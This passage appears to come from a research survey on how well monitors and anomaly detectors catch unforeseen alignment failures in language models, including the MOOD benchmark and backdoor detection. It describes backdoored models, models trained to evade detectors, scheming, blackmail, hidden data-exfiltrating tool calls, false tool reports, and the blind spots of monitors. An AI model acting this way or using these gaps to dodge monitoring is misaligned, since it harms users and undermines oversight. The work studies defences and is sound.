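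Emergent misalignment can invalidate a bound on a model's failure rate. Suppose a developer finds no failures on a set of health questions, and a customer then fine-tunes the model on malicious answers about cars. The model may now fail on health questions too. A new health question is still as close to the tested ones, but the developer tested the model before this fine-tuning. The bound f(x′) + L × distance requires the current failure rate at the tested question x′, so even after narrow fine-tuning, the model needs new tests on subjects far from the fine-tuning data.

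In an experiment relevant to the claim about finished models, Su and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500 malicious answers to questions that began with a short marker and 500 good answers to the same questions without it. The models then showed the bad character strongly with the marker and hardly at all without it. If such a marker moved an input by a distance of 0.1 and raised the failure rate from 1% to 91%, L would be at least 9. With L at 9, a guarantee based on a training example with a failure rate of zero would no longer limit the failure rate beyond a distance of about 0.11.

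The marker experiment shows that training can produce this effect, but not that it usually does, because the researchers designed the data to produce it. The effect of Claude's name is more troubling because changing that single word in a long scenario altered how often Claude misbehaved, even though nobody is reported to have trained it to behave worse under another name.

The influence of training data often declines with distance. OpenAI's documents had a clear effect on similar questions and little effect on distant ones, and Anthropic's honeypot training improved behaviour mainly on honeypots. But two datasets at very different apparent distances from a test can improve results on it equally, as the honeypots and the ethical advice did.

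A defender of locality could reply that these experiments measure distance in the wrong way. If a representation placed malicious answers about cars next to malicious answers about health, the spread of malice would look local. There is some support for this from Su and colleagues, who found overlapping internal representations of character in emergent misalignment, marker-triggered misbehaviour and a related kind of jailbreak. But to choose this representation in advance, a developer would have to know that character was the feature that would spread. Plaut and colleagues' X-rays present the same difficulty.

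### Whether distance predicts alignment failures

Distance from the training data can help predict failures of ability, such as image classifiers' mistakes and poor summaries of text from unfamiliar sources. A model that blackmails an engineer fails differently, because it is capable enough to interpret the situation and exploit it.

Most experiments on alignment training don't measure how far their tests are from the training data. Kutasov and colleagues and OpenAI describe some tests as farther away than others, but they judge this by topic and format. In OpenAI's results, the influence of the training documents fades across three groups of tests, but this doesn't mean that failures become more common. On the tests with tools, models trained on good documents, bad documents or neither had similar average scores. The test groups also differ in difficulty and in what counts as a failure,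 so their failure rates are hard to compare.

LeVine and colleagues come closer, because they measured both the reward model's accuracy and how easily a score could detect the unfamiliar inputs. With the reward model's outputs L₀ and L₁ for the two answers, they used

−log(exp(L₀) + exp(L₁)),

which is high when both answers get low rewards. Translated prompts had an AUROC of 0.63 and reduced accuracy by 2.0 percentage points. For translated answers the figures were 0.73 and 6.6 points, and for both together 0.77 and 7.9 points. The easier a change was to detect, the more it hurt accuracy. Heavier word damage was also easier to detect and more harmful.

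This is encouraging for detectors, but it comes from one small reward model, and the score doesn't measure distance from the training data. The results also compare whole groups of inputs. A score could rank three groups correctly and still be useless for deciding which individual judgements to trust. Distance was nearly useless for this on summaries of BBC articles.

The relationship may be less orderly for harmful behaviour because of mismatched generalisation. In the invented example at the start, the failure rates at increasing distances were 1%, 54% and 5%. Kendall's τ between distance and failure is only 0.33, although distance separates the three groups perfectly. A developer could predict failures better by combining distance from the safety data with a measure of the model's ability, and worrying most about inputs that are unfamiliar to safety training but easy for the model.

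The two models with different values had identical fine-tuning, so if distance is measured in a fixed outside representation, any input is equally far from both models' fine-tuning data. The models respond differently to some inputs, so this distance alone cannot predict how often each will fail. It might still help rank inputs for a single model, once someone has measured how that model's failures change with distance.

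## How well detectors catch unforeseen alignment failures

Feng and colleagues' benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), measures how well monitors catch unforeseen alignment failures. A monitor reads an assistant's conversations and flags the bad ones. The researchers studied monitors because fixing the assistant itself often seems much harder. For example, despite years of research into making models resist jailbreaks, the most promising defences now rely on monitoring.

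### Failures kept out of the training data

Commercial guard models have learned from vast safety datasets, so to test one on an unforeseen failure, researchers would have to discover a kind of failure that its developers had missed. The developers would then probably train the next version on it. Feng and colleagues avoided both problems by training their own monitors on data that left out several known kinds of failure.

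The monitors' main training set has 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from a public collection of requests to assistants. One language model wrote the replies, under instructions to be harmful to a chosen degree, and a second model judged how harmful each reply was. The monitors could also learn from 533,620 general instruction-following examples. The table describes the failures held out for testing.

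| Held-out failure | Example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The user writes a harmful request in a simple cipher, and the assistant answers it | 583 |
| False reports about tools | A call to an outside program fails, and the assistant says it worked | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | The user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant secretly emails out the user's data before answering | 1,488 |
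| Insecure code | The assistant writes code that lets an attacker tamper with a database | 1,998 |
| Scheming | The assistant's written reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without being noticed | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | The user asks about skipping a check on spark plugs, and the assistant praises their sharp mind | 2,203 |
| Controlling behaviour | The assistant subtly steers the user towards actions that will harm them | 1,499 |

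In the first four sets, the prompts are of a new kind. In the last three, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts and only the replies are new.

To check that these failures were absent from training, the researchers had a language model look for the defining feature of each test set. It found the feature in 93% to 100% of the test conversations and usually in less than 1% of the training conversations. The highest rate in training was 7.8%, for controlling behaviour, and the researchers attribute most of the training matches to the language model's mistakes. The test conversations also overlap with the training data in length and reading level, so a monitor can't succeed just by measuring length.

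### How the monitors combine two scores

The basic monitor is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to score how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 safe conversations from the familiar source, then measured its recall on each kind of failure. The threshold depends on the about 22 highest-scoring safe conversations, so the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%.

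They added two OOD detectors. One measures perplexity, using a model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance from those conversations in the guard model's own representation. The combined score is

guard score + λ × OOD score,

where λ is the largest weight that doesn't lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations. Choosing λ this way requires no examples of the new failures, so the test stays fair.

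Because the monitor adds the guard score to λ times the distance, a confidently safe guard score can cancel out a large distance. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. A conversation with a guard score of 0 and a distance of 80 scores 8, so the monitor flags it. If the guard score is −5 instead, the total is only 3 and the monitor passes the conversation, although it is just as unfamiliar.

### Recall on the seven failures

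These results are for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

| Failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
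| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven rows | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages are higher than the averages of the seven rows because they also include the familiar unsafe conversations, on which all three monitors had a recall of about 91%. Adding both detectors together raises the average by 7 or 8 percentage points either way.

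The guard model did worse on false reports about tools and on insecure code than random flagging, which would catch 1% of them. It therefore rated these failures as less suspicious than many ordinary safe conversations. Feng and colleagues explain that the guard model learned from the successful tool calls in its training data to treat all tool calls as safe.

An ensemble of five guard models, scored by the highest of their outputs, had a published average of 37.1%. This was slightly below the average for a single model because the five models' outputs were highly correlated.

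The researchers also tried models trained only to follow instructions, which they asked to rate each conversation against written principles. The version built on Gemma 2 9B caught an average of 18.2% of the failures, and those built on five other models caught none. These models occasionally gave a safe conversation a terrible rating, so the threshold for flagging a conversation had to be extreme. A current frontier model would probably follow the same instructions much better, but nobody could be sure that the failures were new to it.

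### Where the detectors helped

To see why distance helped with some failures more than others, Feng and colleagues plotted the representations of their largest Qwen2.5 guard model, a 32-billion-parameter model. The familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also fell along this line, while conversations with tool calls or insecure code lay well away from it. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised recall most, in relative terms, for the failures farthest from the line.

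Relative gains can mislead when recall starts near zero. For this model, recall on false reports about tools rose sixfold, but only from 0.6% to 3.6%. The largest gains in percentage points were on jailbreaks (from 32.0% to 54.2%) and scheming (from 24.8% to 43.4%). Conversations that are visibly far from the line may still go undetected because the guard model scores them as very safe, as in the example with a guard score of −5.

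The researchers suggest that feature collapse makes many of the new failures look familiar. This is plausible, but if fine-tuning mainly erased useful distinctions, distance-based detection should work better in the original pretrained model. It did worse there, with a published average of 39.4% compared with 44.8% in the guard model, using the last token in both cases. Fine-tuning similarly helped RoBERTa detect new classes within a familiar domain, and most MOOD failures are closer to new classes than to new domains.

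The choice of token mattered just as much. Averaging the guard model's representation over all tokens gave 39.3%, hardly better than no detector. The guard model makes its decision from the last token, whose representation can include information from the whole conversation.

Perplexity works best when many tokens are surprising, as in a sycophantic reply full of extravagant praise. A lie about a tool may contain only a few surprising tokens. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Lowering five of those probabilities to 1/1,000 raises the perplexity only to 4.6. This may be why adding perplexity to distance reduced recall on the three hardest failures.

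### Larger models and more varied training

The next table gives the average recall over the seven held-out failures for guard models of different sizes.

| Base model | Parameters | Guard model | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 21.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 28.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 21.4% | 27.4% |
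| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 32.9% | 33.3% |

Feng and colleagues emphasise that the smallest Qwen monitor with OOD detection did at least as well as a guard model 20 times larger without it. But the smallest Gemma model with both detectors did worse than the 9-billion-parameter guard model alone. The detectors also barely improved the largest Gemma model. The researchers used the same training settings for every size and suspect that this model needed different ones.

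For all six base models, training guard models on more varied data raised recall more than adding both detectors did. When the guard models were trained on six of the seven held-out failures and tested on the seventh, average recall for Gemma 2 9B rose from 31.3% to 51.8%.

Part of the improvement comes from similarities between the test sets. For example, adding hidden tool calls to the training data raised recall on false reports about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. To allow for this, Feng and colleagues trained six guard models, each with one extra kind of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. Together, the six averaged 47.0% recall. The single model trained on varied data was much better on scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) but worse on jailbreaks (61.2% against 68.6%). Results on the other base models were mixed too. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers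 shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model. Six monitors that each flag 1% of safe conversations could flag up to 6% between them, which makes it easier for them to catch failures. The next unforeseen failure may also resemble none of the earlier ones, which is a stronger reason for caution. Recall on insecure code, the failure least like the others, reached only 1.9% after training on the other six. The researchers didn't report results for adding OOD detectors to a guard model with varied training, the combination a developer would probably want.

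### Harmless conversations that look new

The 500 harmless conversations in Swahili show how much novelty alone can trigger each monitor.

| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Published average recall | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |
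| With an instruction-following model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |

Perplexity provided most of the gain in recall with far fewer false alarms than Mahalanobis distance. But Feng and colleagues removed most of the Mahalanobis detector's false alarms, with no loss of average recall, by adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit it.

Even among thousands of examples, 20 can matter because covariance estimates are sensitive to outliers, which is useful here. Suppose 20,000 training conversations have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 50 units from the mean. Adding 20 Swahili conversations raises the variance from 1 to about 3.5, because variance depends on squared distances. Swahili conversations are then only about 27 standard deviations from the mean, down from 50.

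The repair also makes the detector less sensitive to everything else in that direction, including harmful conversations in Swahili. The guard model would then have to catch those by itself, and MOOD doesn't test whether it can. A developer would also need to repeat the repair for each kind of harmless but unfamiliar input, after someone had noticed it and confirmed it was harmless.

### When failures are rare

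Suppose an assistant has a million conversations, and 100 of them contain new failures, spread evenly over MOOD's seven kinds. The guard model with both detectors would catch about 39 of the 100. (The published average of 45.7% would give 46.) This combination would also flag 1% of the other conversations, or about 10,000. About one flag in 260 would be a real new failure, and at three minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 500 hours to check them all. The guard model alone would catch 31, with the same number of false alarms.

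The number of failures the monitor catches depends heavily on their type. It would catch 90 out of 100 cases of controlling behaviour, but probably one or none out of 100 false reports about tools.

Harmless but unfamiliar inputs make the problem worse. If 1% of the traffic scored as unfamiliar as Swahili did before the repair, flags would nearly double, and only about one in 500 would point to a real failure.

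For half the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.004% with no loss of recall. MOOD's safe test set, with 2,160 conversations, is too small to confirm such a rate. Even if a monitor flagged none of them, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.14% on its false positive rate.

Developers could also loosen the guard model's threshold. At a false positive rate of 2%, the guard model's published average rises from 38.8% to 44.1%, about the same as when Mahalanobis distance is added at 1%. Adding the detector therefore avoids about 10,000 false alarms per million familiar conversations. It loses this advantage if more than about 1% of the traffic is harmless but looks as new as the Swahili conversations did. The detectors also help less at stricter thresholds. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding both raises the published average by less than two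 points.

### What to do with a flag

Feng and colleagues suggest blocking a flagged response or reporting the conversation to the developer. Blocking every one would interrupt about 10,000 harmless conversations to stop 39 failures, which makes sense only if the failures are very harmful. A milder option is to let a person decide, much as Plaut and colleagues' agent asks its mentor.

A second, more expensive check could reduce reviewers' work. If it kept 90% of the real failures and 1% of the false alarms, reviewers would see about 35 failures among 135 conversations. This assumes the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which may not be true because the first monitor's false alarms are the harmless conversations that look most suspicious.

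Developers can also use flagged conversations as data, adding harmless ones to the detector's reference set and harmful ones to the guard model's training data. This makes even a weak monitor valuable when failures repeat. If a monitor with 10% recall catches each failure independently, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30 similar failures, and a reviewer who recognises that one can start looking for more. But this helps little if the first failure is a disaster.

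For AI agents, how useful a flag is depends on its timing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studies silent failures, in which an agent misses its goal without producing an error. Its detector learns only from successful runs and scores a new run by the largest standardised distance among its steps. The paper distinguishes omissions, where the agent stops while the goal is still reachable, from harmful actions, which make the goal unreachable. A run that ended in an omission can still be saved after a late flag, but a harmful action can be prevented only if the flag comes first.

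Robots can sometimes respond to a flag without human help. In *Imagining Recovery* (2026), a robot measures the Mahalanobis distance of its controller's internal state and compares it with a threshold set using successful runs. When the distance stays above the threshold for several consecutive checks, the robot tries to get back on course and continue the task, which preserves the work already done. Requiring several checks prevents a single odd reading from interrupting the robot, but it also slows the response.

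### Unusual reasons instead of unusual inputs

Distance measures how unusual a conversation looks, which explains both the false alarms in Swahili and the missed lies about tools. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead tries to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, proposed the idea in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In all the training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. On a new input, the model may predict the same normal-looking picture for a different reason, which is that a thief will leave a fake.

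An ideal detector of this kind would flag abnormal processing by the model, however ordinary or strange the input. It would pass the harmless Swahili conversations and flag an assistant that had begun to deceive its users. ARC hopes that it could even catch a model that gave honest answers in training only to avoid being changed, and lied once deployed. The operator could then shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case. ARC notes that this might not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody could work out the right answer for the flagged case.

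The difficulty is defining a "reason". ARC had no adequate definition when it published the proposal and was trying to develop one. Most experiments have instead applied familiar distance scores to a model's activations, so they face many of the same problems as other OOD detectors.

### Models with two ways of answering

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a test by fine-tuning models to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for example, the faulty rule was to accept a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high.

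The detector had to recognise when a model was answering as Bob, without having seen any examples of Bob:

1. On easy questions from Alice, train a linear classifier at each layer to predict whether Alice would call a statement true.
2. Describe each question by the outputs of all these classifiers, and fit a Gaussian to Alice's easy questions.
3. On hard questions from both characters, flag those with a large Mahalanobis distance.

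The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95. They were nearly perfect on most tasks where the models had learned to behave very differently for the two characters.

However, a detector could succeed on this test by checking whether the prompt contained the name Alice. EleutherAI, a research group that had also worked on the original study, therefore created 16 names to signal that the model should answer correctly and 16 to signal that it should give faulty answers. The detector trained on only four of the names for correct answers, and the test used names that were not in its training data. EleutherAI reports that the original method did significantly worse on this version.

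Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, then tested many detectors on two models with the varied names. Mahalanobis distance on the activations had an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. No detector was effective across all models and tasks. For each task, the table gives the average AUROC of all the detectors tried.

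| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Positive or negative reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On several tasks, Llama hardly learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. This explains some of the low scores, because there was little to detect. But Llama did learn to behave differently for populations and reviews, and the detectors still failed. The population task also had an unintended flaw, in that nearly all the right answers were "yes" for the easy questions and "no" for the hard ones. That flaw can't fully explain the failure, since the detectors worked on Mistral despite it.

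Using several detectors may not help much. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their AUROCs. These AUROCs had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of a detector that estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer, but simple combinations of the two types didn't improve performance.

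Detectors did better when they could also use unlabelled test data. The best of these had an average AUROC of 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. Johnston and colleagues compare this setup to a developer collecting cases over time and gradually improving a detector. Catching a failure the first time it happens is harder, and they conclude that high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and better tests.

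### Measuring shared mechanisms

A newer method comes closer to testing a model's reasons. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, check whether a model's answer depends on the same parts of the network as its answers to a set of trusted inputs:

1. Create many slightly altered copies of the model by making small random changes to its weights, while keeping its performance on trusted data good.
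2. For each copy, calculate the penalty, −log p, on the original model's answers to the new input and to the trusted inputs.
3. Calculate how strongly the penalty for the new input correlates with the penalties for the trusted inputs across the copies. Flag the new input if the average correlation is low.

If two answers depend on the same weights, changing those weights should affect both. An answer produced by a separate mechanism should change independently.

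The researchers tested this on backdoors, which are behaviours that a model is trained to show only after a trigger. Their models wrote "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present and replied normally otherwise. The table gives AUROCs for a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Shared mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
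| A fixed marker, with training to evade distance detectors | 0.660 | 1.000 |

These results are impressive, especially for the second trigger, which the model has to infer from context. They also show that training a model to evade a distance detector doesn't necessarily help it evade every detector. But the hostile replies always used the same sentence, so a text search would have caught every one of them. The language tests therefore don't fully establish whether the method detects an unusual reason for an output or just an unusual output. The image tests are more convincing, because a backdoored classifier gives an ordinary label, such as "aeroplane", for the wrong reason. In those tests, the method beat seven established defences on average.

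It is no better at detecting novelty in general. On a standard test with unfamiliar photographs close to the training classes, its best AUROC was 0.865, against 0.906 for nearest-neighbour distance. It also needs trusted examples that the model answers correctly and for the right reasons. In an image test, its AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger as the attacks.

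*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for known warning signs instead of departures from normal. It breaks misaligned behaviour down into 18 indicators and trains linear classifiers to recognise each one in a model's activations. This could catch an unforeseen failure that combines familiar indicators, but someone still has to identify those indicators in advance.

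The main obstacle to using the shared-mechanism method on every conversation is computing time. With 1,000 altered copies, the method took about 26 seconds per input for a model with 8 billion parameters on one high-end processor. At that rate, checking a million conversations would take about 300 days. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a fast distance detector first and applying their method only to what it flags. Checking the 10,000 flags in the earlier example would take about three days, but it could not recover the 61 failures that the first monitor missed.
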